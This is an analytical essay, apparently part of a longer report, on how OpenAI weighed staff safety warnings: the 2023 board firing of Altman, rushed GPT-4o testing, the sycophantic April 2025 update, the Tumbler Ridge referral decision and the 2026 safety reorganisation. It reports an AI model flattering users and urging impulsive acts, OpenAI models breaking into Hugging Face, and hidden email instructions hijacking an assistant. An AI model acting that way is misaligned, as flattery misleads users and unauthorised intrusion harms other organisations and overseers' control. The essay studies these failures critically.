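The Turbo dispute reached the directors in the autumn of 2023, along with many other complaints about Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, telephoned Toner and suggested that she speak to Murati. Al-Sibai, drawing on Hagey's book in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, writes that Murati told Toner that Altman had brought someone from human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati for weeks, until Murati promised not to share certain information with the directors. If this is accurate, Altman had been obstructing the escalation path to the board before anyone used it.

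The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and sent it to them in a self-deleting email. Most of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had relied on her for the memo's allegation about Turbo's safety review, had not asked Kwon about it, and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board.

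The directors were mainly judging whether they could trust Altman. Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", not any single act, led to the firing. A few weeks after the firing, she said the cause was a lack of trust and not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive the week Altman was fired, also ruled out a dispute over safety, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. The firing is therefore not an example of a board stepping in to stop a dangerous launch.

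The directors' trust in Altman was still closely connected to safety, because they depended on him for information. Toner said that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about this. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account agrees with Toner's on this point. McCauley said that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them.

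On 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, four of the six directors, voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They made Murati interim chief executive. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave staff no examples.

Within days the directors had lost control of the company. Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Nearly all the employees, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman came back. Microsoft also intervened. The directors reinstated Altman, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

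The two people who supplied the evidence turned against the decision to dismiss Altman. Murati had brought complaints to the directors, but she testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and said that they had not followed a process that could be trusted and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever had wanted Altman dismissed, but he later said under oath that the directors had rushed the process because they were inexperienced.

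The directors' silence probably did the most damage. In thezvi's reading of Hagey's reporting, they kept quiet largely to protect Murati, because so much of their evidence came from her. That would explain why they published nothing, but not why they didn't give their reasons to Murati, whom they were asking to run the company. Employees who had heard no reason for the firing had little cause to side with four directors against a successful chief executive.

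This escalation got further than most, because the concern reached directors who had the formal power to act on it and did. But they could not run OpenAI without its staff, or win the staff over without evidence that might expose their source. An outside investigator, appointed before the vote, might have given them findings they could publish without naming Murati. The directors also chose the most drastic remedy available. Ordering the safety board to report directly to them would have dealt with the three features, India, and Turbo, and it is hard to imagine 700 people threatening to resign over that. However, it would not have addressed the rest of Sutskever's memo, and the directors may have thought Altman would find a way around any smaller measure.

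Of the four who voted to fire Altman, only D'Angelo remained a director. Campbell testified that she was concerned about the new directors because they did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

### Nine days or less for GPT-4o

Six months later, in May 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could work with speech and images as well as text. This time the analysts tested the model before launch, but reportedly had too little time. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* relays a Washington Post investigation in which unnamed sources said leaders had pressed the safety team to complete a new testing protocol in under a week to meet a fixed launch date. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the team ran its tests, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process."

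Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reports a different figure, also from unnamed sources, of nine days to test the model's safety. The two figures may well describe the same period. Nine calendar days contain between five and seven working days, so a person counting only working days could honestly have said "under a week". Or the team may have had nine days for all its safety work and spent part of that time on the new protocol. Neither outlet gives start and end dates, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right, but in both accounts the team had less than two weeks.

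The party invitations show that OpenAI had chosen a launch date before it had the safety results, which is normal for a product launch. They are some evidence that a bad result would not have moved the date, but OpenAI could still have cancelled the party. The reports describe no bad result that would have tested this.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said that the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process". A member of the preparedness team also said that the company had met its obligations, but conceded that the schedule had been tight and that the approach was "just not the best way to do it". These statements are compatible with the complaint, because a team can finish its tests, as Ruth could in five days, and still have no time to fix what it finds. The preparedness employee's concession is perhaps the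 most useful evidence about GPT-4o, because it came from someone defending the company.

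## Two OpenAI decisions in which specialists were heard and overruled

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model whose staff testers had complained in 2024 of having too little time. Before the update launched, some expert testers said they thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. In June 2025, some of the staff who discussed a ChatGPT user's violent messages urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the police. The leaders declined, and in February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The second decision concerned a police referral, not a launch, but it is one of the few cases in which a concern can be traced from OpenAI's analysts to its leaders.

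### How OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. For each update, engineers often test many small changes separately and then combine them into a single model for review.

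For the April update, engineers added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (flattering people and agreeing with whatever they say). The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

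OpenAI described four main kinds of check before a launch:

| Stage | What OpenAI looks at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks in maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model behaves in conversation, as judged by experienced model designers | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
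| Safety evaluations | Mainly whether a malicious user can get harmful help, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reported failure, but no test for sycophancy |
| Small user tests (A/B tests) | Ratings, preferences and usage among a few users who get the new version | Users seemed to like it |

Of these, OpenAI calls only the safety evaluations "blocking". It also tested for problems such as deception, but mostly to track progress. The testers had therefore noticed a kind of problem that did not normally stop a launch. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised ten days earlier, did not apply either, because it covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

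### What the testers said about version HH

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the internal debate. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article. Engineers had built many candidates for the update, and OpenAI chose the few with the best intelligence and safety scores and tried them on real users. The clear winner was a version that staff came to call HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and his product team had come to treat the rate at which people returned as an important measure of success.

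The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. One member said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The newspaper's account makes the decision look worse than OpenAI's does. OpenAI writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. If so, whoever approved the launch had only a vague complaint to consider. In the newspaper's account, the team had already named the problem, which OpenAI had told its models to avoid in its published rules. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the people who made the decision, but then the team needed a better escalation path.

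Neither account names the person who approved the launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025), by four former US government technologists, listed that person's identity among its open questions.

### Why an unquantified worry loses to a number

OpenAI describes the choice as whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". With the choice framed that way, the testers were always likely to lose. A product manager can measure the return rate in a sample of users and estimate how much a week's delay would cost, but nobody can compare "it feels off" with those figures. It also gives the engineers nothing to fix, and an executive can easily dismiss it as a matter of taste.

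However, the user tests were poor evidence against this worry. Suppose the testers fear that a model flatters people too much. Users will probably rate it highly if the testers are right, because many people enjoy flattery, but also if they are wrong and the model is simply better. If good ratings were about equally likely in both cases, a manager who saw a 30% chance that the testers were right before the user test should still see a 30% chance afterwards. OpenAI later accepted part of this point, writing that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show how the model was doing on sycophancy.

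OpenAI's decision is partly defensible, because experts who spend days with a new model will often find something they dislike. If the testers had said the same about all five earlier updates and nothing had gone wrong, OpenAI could reasonably have discounted their impression of this one. OpenAI does not say in its account how often testers raise such doubts, so a single well-known case in which they were right is a poor guide to how much weight their next warning deserves.

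OpenAI could also have asked the testers to measure their impression, as Ruth did with her 500 hostile emails. A tester could write 100 terrible business plans, show them to HH and to the previous version, and count how often each one praised them. This might take a day. Users did something similar as soon as the update came out. One asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI was preparing one. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made that part of its launch reviews.

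### The rollback and the promise

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot annoying in this way, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because doing so would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. So within days of the failed launch, the company again accepted some flattery to keep measured improvements. This may have been sensible in an emergency, since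 the March version was familiar and ready to use.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that their newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The decision to launch HH can't account for all of this harm, because HH was available for only a few days. Some of the harm began earlier, and people continued to have such conversations with other versions through the summer.

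In its account of 2 May, OpenAI concluded that there was no such thing as a "small" launch. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block one, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if user tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its reviews and to consider an extra trial phase for volunteers.

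Under these rules, a tester's impression is a formal reason to stop a launch. This improves the testers' position, but the promise doesn't specify how strong the impression must be or who judges its strength. An executive who reads the testers' comments, finds them unconvincing and launches anyway has arguably kept the promise.

There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI has kept it. Georgetown Law noted that by July 2025 the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and researchers at Stanford and MIT found that it handled mental health crises better. But OpenAI could have made these improvements without letting a tester stop a launch.

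The pressure that had favoured HH also returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A growth target does not break the promise, but it gives managers a reason to interpret it narrowly. The two reporters do not describe any launch that OpenAI has since stopped because of a tester's impression, though such a case could easily have stayed private.

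### The account that OpenAI banned but did not report

In June 2025 an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI sent it to human reviewers to determine whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company. She then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the attack. In April, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

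The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed sources, made the internal debate public. Over several days the user had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw a sign of possible real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral to police.

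The newspaper reported that "some" employees wanted to call the police but did not say what the others thought. The leaders may have sided with one group of staff against another, which would be a milder kind of overruling than rejecting a unanimous recommendation. Later accounts have obscured the leaders' role. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's retelling for Fortune, the dozen employees seem to have made the final decision.

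OpenAI said the case did not meet its criteria for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. It said it also weighs users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, repeated the explanation in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

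The reviewers could have been right that this user was dangerous even if the leaders were right that the case did not meet the rule, because a threat can be credible without being imminent. If the leaders applied the rule correctly, the problem was the rule itself. Even with hindsight, it is debatable whether the danger was imminent in June, since the attack came eight months later.

OpenAI also judged the case without information that the police had. Officers had visited the user's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Messages that looked inconclusive to OpenAI might have alarmed an officer who knew this. Nobody has established that a referral would have prevented the attack.

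### What the lawsuits allege and what OpenAI denies

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026. Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September, and British Columbia and the local school board sued on 21 September. By November there were 41 suits, according to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026).

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. McIntyre reports a narrower claim, that two employees who reviewed the account made the recommendation. If this is right, the people who had looked at the evidence most closely were among those who wanted to act on it. The alleged conclusion was that the threat was credible, which was only half of OpenAI's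 test.

The September complaints added the allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled the investigators, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), an NPR report. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, heads the team, which handles public relations, public policy and political relationships. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The legal phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim but do not know it at first hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

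Jason Kwon, the former general counsel whose account of GPT-4 Turbo had contradicted Altman's, was by then chief strategy officer. He told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original referral decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon. He also denied that political or public relations factors played any part.

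Kwon's denial is specific, and internal messages could disprove it, so he would be taking a risk if it were untrue. But he was defending his own department, and in the statement NPR quoted, he did not name who made the decision or deny that some staff had urged a referral. If the denial is accurate, it rules out the most damaging motive, but those staff were still overruled.

It matters who made the decision because that person's role affects what they stood to lose. A head of public relations might worry about headlines saying that ChatGPT reports its users to the police. An executive in charge of investigations and legal affairs has a better claim to decide, though he too helps manage a company that wants people to confide in its product. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at safety systems were "the same people who make money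 from it". He was arguing for regulation and did not claim to know how OpenAI had handled this case.

### A looser referral rule

OpenAI has since changed its rule. In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that the company had consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months ago" and made its criteria more flexible. Under the new rule, OpenAI can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary said OpenAI would refer the banned account if the company discovered it today.

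Global News asked when the change took effect and got no answer. If it was "several months" before 26 February, the change came before the shooting, and OpenAI could have checked its old cases against the new rule while the user was still alive. After the shooting, the Canadian government asked for such a check, and Altman told the minister it was already under way, according to The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*.

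OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. The total does not show how many of the people referred were dangerous. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 wrote something that alarmed a reviewer, that would be 500 people a week, most of whom would probably never hurt anyone. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argued that companies should be more open about their policies and not simply report more people.

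### What the courts have decided

No court has yet ruled on who made the decision or whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law journal article, OpenAI broke no Canadian law and would have broken no American law had the events happened in the United States. That may not settle a negligence claim. Jung Ho-seon (2026), a South Korean lawyer, pointed out in a column for the news site iNews24 that OpenAI set the threshold itself. The fact that a case fell below it does not prove that the company had no legal duty to report. The courts will have to judge whether the threshold met the legal standard of care.

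The plaintiffs rely partly on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling that led to a duty on psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, noted in September that nobody had successfully applied it to an AI company. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, argues that ChatGPT acted like a therapist to the attacker. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. OpenAI had earlier asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

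In the latest ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's chat logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The logs may help outsiders judge how specific her messages were, and therefore how reasonable the leaders' decision was. But the plaintiffs will need OpenAI's internal records to learn what the investigators told their superiors and who answered them. Jung recommends that companies keep unalterable records of the reasons for such decisions and the chain of approval.

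### The standard of proof, and who applies it

Better access would not have changed either decision. The testers could use the model, the reviewers could read the conversations, and OpenAI considered both groups' concerns. Both groups lost because they could not prove as much as the decision-makers wanted. OpenAI's written rules barred its models from flattering people, but none of its launch tests measured flattery, so the testers had only their own judgment to set against good metrics. OpenAI did have a threshold for police referrals, but meeting it required signs of imminent violence. In both cases, the burden of proof fell on the people giving the warning, as it did when NASA managers asked engineers to prove that a launch was dangerous.

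The proof needed to act on a warning should depend on the harm from a false alarm (C) and the additional harm from ignoring a warning that turns out to be right (H). Acting is worthwhile if the chance that the warning is right exceeds C/(C+H). If delaying a good update for a week does 1 unit of harm, and releasing a harmful one does 9 additional units, any chance of harm above 10% justifies the delay. Unease among experienced testers could easily put the chance above 10%. A delay would have left ChatGPT's users with the version they already had, so I think launching HH was a mistake even given what OpenAI knew at the time.

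The referral is a harder case. A mistaken referral may send police to someone's home over a private conversation or a piece of fiction. The possible harm from an attack is also far greater, but the chance that any one flagged user will attack someone is tiny. A strict rule for referrals was therefore defensible in general, but less so for an account that had already alarmed several of the employees who discussed it, because their concern suggested that this user was more likely to be dangerous than most. OpenAI could have asked an outside threat expert for a second opinion before deciding whether to contact the police.

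The same evidence can also look stronger or weaker depending on who judges it. Turley oversaw the GPT-4o update while his team was measuring success partly by how often people came back, so the favourable number was one his team wanted to see. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the two sides dispute the decision-makers' motives.

Both concerns fell outside the Preparedness Framework, so the framework gave the Safety Advisory Group no role in either decision. Staff who disagreed could not easily use OpenAI's procedure for reporting violations of the framework. OpenAI has since loosened both standards, but neither its account of the sycophancy episode nor O'Leary's letter names the person who makes the final decision when specialists and managers disagree.

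## OpenAI's transfer of safety staff into research teams in 2026

Wired reported on 10 July 2026 that OpenAI was putting its safety teams under a research executive and that its head of safety systems was leaving. Over the next three months, the company divided the assessment of catastrophic risks among several people, slowed one model, held back another, and lost the man who had led the writing of its launch safety reports. These events are the closest thing to a live test of embedding at an AI company, but a poor one, because OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, preparing a stock market listing and losing executives.

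### Three teams that OpenAI closed earlier

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. The team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

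Leike said publicly that he resigned because his disagreements with OpenAI's leaders had reached a breaking point and "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). The New Yorker's figures support him. They also suggest that having a separate team is not enough, because Superalignment was separate and led by one of OpenAI's most senior scientists, yet still could not get the computing power it needed.

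The AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. He seems to have left on good terms. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes his announcement, in which he wrote that a job at a nonprofit would give him "more of an ability to publish freely and more independence". Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune that staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Brundage's reason for leaving fits this account, though he made no such accusation.

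The third team, Mission Alignment, lasted 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and reassigned its members, as Ropek reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and left in July. Gizmodo suggested that people who lead safety work at OpenAI don't stay in the job long.

The July reorganisation matters more for launches than the three team closures, because it changed who manages the people who test models before release. The closures are better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of risk analysts being shut out of launch decisions. Superalignment did long-term research, AGI Readiness gave policy advice, and there is no public sign that closing any of the three teams took a reviewer out of a launch decision.

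### The new reporting lines

Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems in 2024. His work included the evaluations for dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework requires. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety, a new post. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke, at first on an interim basis.

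| Responsibility | Before July 2026 | By mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive in charge of the safety teams | Not reported | Mia Glaese, who is also responsible for research |
| Head of safety systems | Johannes Heidecke | Saachi Jain |
| Assessing catastrophic risks | A Preparedness team under Dylan Scandinaro | Separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who report to Jain, according to OpenAI |

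The Next Web does not name the person Heidecke reported to. It describes the July transfer as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, so the safety staff may have had less independence before the transfer than the news suggested.

Nobody reported a change to the decision rules. The Safety Advisory Group still advises, and the chief executive or a delegate still decides. But the group and the board's Safety and Security Committee both rely on test results that other people prepare. If a manager pressures those people to soften a result, everyone above them sees the softened version.

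### Chen's argument for integration, and the critics' reply

Chen wrote that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. The call for an earlier role suggests that safety staff had been joining these decisions later than they should have.

Suppose Ruth's company makes the head of model research her manager. She now learns in February that engineers are training the email assistant to pay bills, and she persuades them to include training examples in which it ignores instructions hidden in emails. This probably works better than adding a filter in May. But in May, 10 of her 500 hostile emails still succeed, and she wants to delay the launch. Her manager would have to take her objection to the vice president, after promising him a finished model.

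Critics cited by The Next Web say that a safety team inside research has less independence than a separate one, and less leverage to delay or block a product. When research and safety had different heads, a serious disagreement between them had to go to someone above both. Glaese can now settle such a disagreement herself, without the chief executive or the board hearing of it.

Glaese runs research, not the ChatGPT business, which counts in OpenAI's favour. Jain's staff therefore do not report to the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But researchers also want their models released, particularly when a rival might release one first.

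Under the EU's Code of Practice, the executive who monitors systemic risk cannot also run research, so Glaese's job after the reorganisation seems to rule her out. OpenAI could comply by giving the role to someone outside research, but it has not named anyone in its published framework.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. According to the newspaper, OpenAI divided these duties by subject among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described the change as part of a restructuring.

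OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, which added the statement to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said the company had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

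Both accounts describe separate people in charge of separate risks, which The Next Web noted was not in dispute, but they differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's statement covers the leaders and their manager but omits where the rest of the staff work, which would largely settle the question. In substance, OpenAI is right if the analysts still meet as a group under Jain and compare results, and the Financial Times is right if each works for a research team and only the leaders talk to Jain.

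Nobody appears to have lost a job, but the team lost its leader. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February, moved about five months later to a narrower role studying the implications of AI that can improve itself. Until then, one named person had led the assessment of whether a model was dangerous enough to need further safeguards. The Next Web worried that no single team now had a complete view. According to OpenAI, Jain has one, though she also runs the rest of safety systems.

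Someone who looks across all the risk areas can notice a risk that falls between two of them. For example, a model might be good at hacking and also tend to ignore limits when it is working hard to finish a task. A cybersecurity analyst might rate its hacking skill correctly but not ask whether the company's own test environment could contain it.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the Preparedness team still existed, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI dismantled an arrangement that was working. The break-in does not prove that the team did its job badly, because it is not public whether the team had warned that this could happen. The Next Web also gave a fair argument for splitting the team, that a central group can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". An analyst who sits beside the engineers can ask them for a fix the same day.

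### The August slowdown and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

About a week after the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra's hacking ability, and it paused part of the work on the model. Making such judgments had been the team's job. OpenAI has not said who raised the concern or who made the decision.

The slowdown is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of the reorganisation, since OpenAI recognised a very inconvenient result and acted on it a month after safety staff moved under Glaese. But it would probably have done the same under the old structure, because its own framework left it little choice and it had just had to admit that its models had attacked another company. The people who ran the tests had also spent most of the year in the old structure, and some of the testing may well have begun there. OpenAI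 released Astra in early September, so the launch slipped by only weeks.

Around the start of October, OpenAI held back an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. Jain said the model did not meet the high standards required, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). That article called the decision a delay, while The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) called it a cancellation. OpenAI also paused training on its most advanced models until it had added more safeguards.

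GPT-4o's tests in 2024 produced no bad result, so they did not show whether OpenAI would move the launch date over one. This time there was a bad result, and OpenAI did not release the model as planned. The tests must have finished early enough to affect the decision, as Chen had promised, and the head of safety explained that decision under her own name. An executive who regarded safety staff as a nuisance probably would not have asked her to do that.

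This is still a weak test of independence. Sam Altman was publicly urging the industry to slow down, and in September he had said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Jain was therefore asking for something her chief executive already said he wanted. The delay also caused little disruption, because customers could keep using the Astra model they had received a month earlier. Critics of the reorganisation worry about a launch that Jain opposes and Glaese, Chen and Altman all want, but no such case has become public.

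In August, The Next Web proposed judging OpenAI by whether it announced its next pause itself or left others to discover it. OpenAI passed that test when Jain publicly explained the GPT-6.1 decision. But the test doesn't show whether a company overrules analysts who ask for other pauses. A better test would compare the number of delays Jain's staff request with the number they get, though OpenAI publishes neither figure.

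### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, the week of the GPT-6.1 decision, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had resigned from OpenAI because its "culture is broken". He had spent three and a half years there and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 model launches. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026), he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework.

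*Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, a Talking Points Memo summary of Robinson's interview with Ezra Klein, described him as a conduit between the teams building the models and the interested public. He is not a programmer. His team had to find out what a model could do and what might go wrong with it, then explain this in plain language. Someone in that job learns whether the tests were finished when the report was due, but is less likely to know who argued with whom before the chief executive approved the launch.

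In the widely quoted passages of his essay, Robinson wrote that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take enough care, as Constantin reported. He does not say there that anyone kept analysts out of a decision or ignored their advice. He complains more broadly of haste, which affects engineers as well as analysts. If he is right, analysts who move into research teams will learn sooner what the engineers are doing, but will also work on the engineers' rushed schedule.

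He mainly objects to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing models, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he calls this trial and error and writes that it "guarantees periodic failures" whose scale grows as the systems become more capable, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The method has advantages when failures are small and reversible, as when OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but withdrawing a model does not undo a break-in to someone else's computers.

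Robinson's testimony deserves more weight than a complaint about one bad launch, because he worked on 12 launches. Most of that work came before July 2026, so the reorganisation can't be the main cause of the haste he describes. He also left after the August slowdown, so he knew that OpenAI could slow down and still thought its culture unfit for the work. Some readers quoted by 凤凰网 suspected that people like him develop a conscience only after getting rich, and wanted them to disclose their shareholdings. Money may have made it easier for him to leave, but it gave him no obvious reason to invent a complaint. If he still owns shares, he could lose money by harming OpenAI's reputation.

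He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and aviation, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that no single human mistake leads to disaster. He called for government regulation of this kind in his interview with Klein. Although he helped write the rules, he also thinks that rules and laws are not enough without a change of culture.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. Neither statement addresses the pace of launches. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra answered Robinson better than its reply did, though one delay isn't enough to show that the company has changed how it usually handles launches.

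The backup Robinson wants also depends on the independence that the critics say OpenAI has given up. Suppose two groups of analysts check the same model and each misses 10% of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both. But if the same executive can shorten both checks to meet a launch date, the groups will tend to miss the same faults, and the share that both miss will rise towards 10%. Glaese now manages all of OpenAI's safety teams, so a second check by another of those teams would have this weakness. Outside testers are more promising because she does not decide their promotions, but they too need enough time with the version OpenAI plans to release.

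## Risk reviewers at Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Reviewers at Google also depended on one manager in March 2023, when the company was about to release Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT. Two employees whose job was to review AI products recommended blocking the launch. Their manager, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their assessment, according to a New York Times article that Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

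Staff at Microsoft, Meta and xAI have also described warnings that their companies rejected, although some of these staff had much less standing than Google's reviewers.

### The Bard assessment

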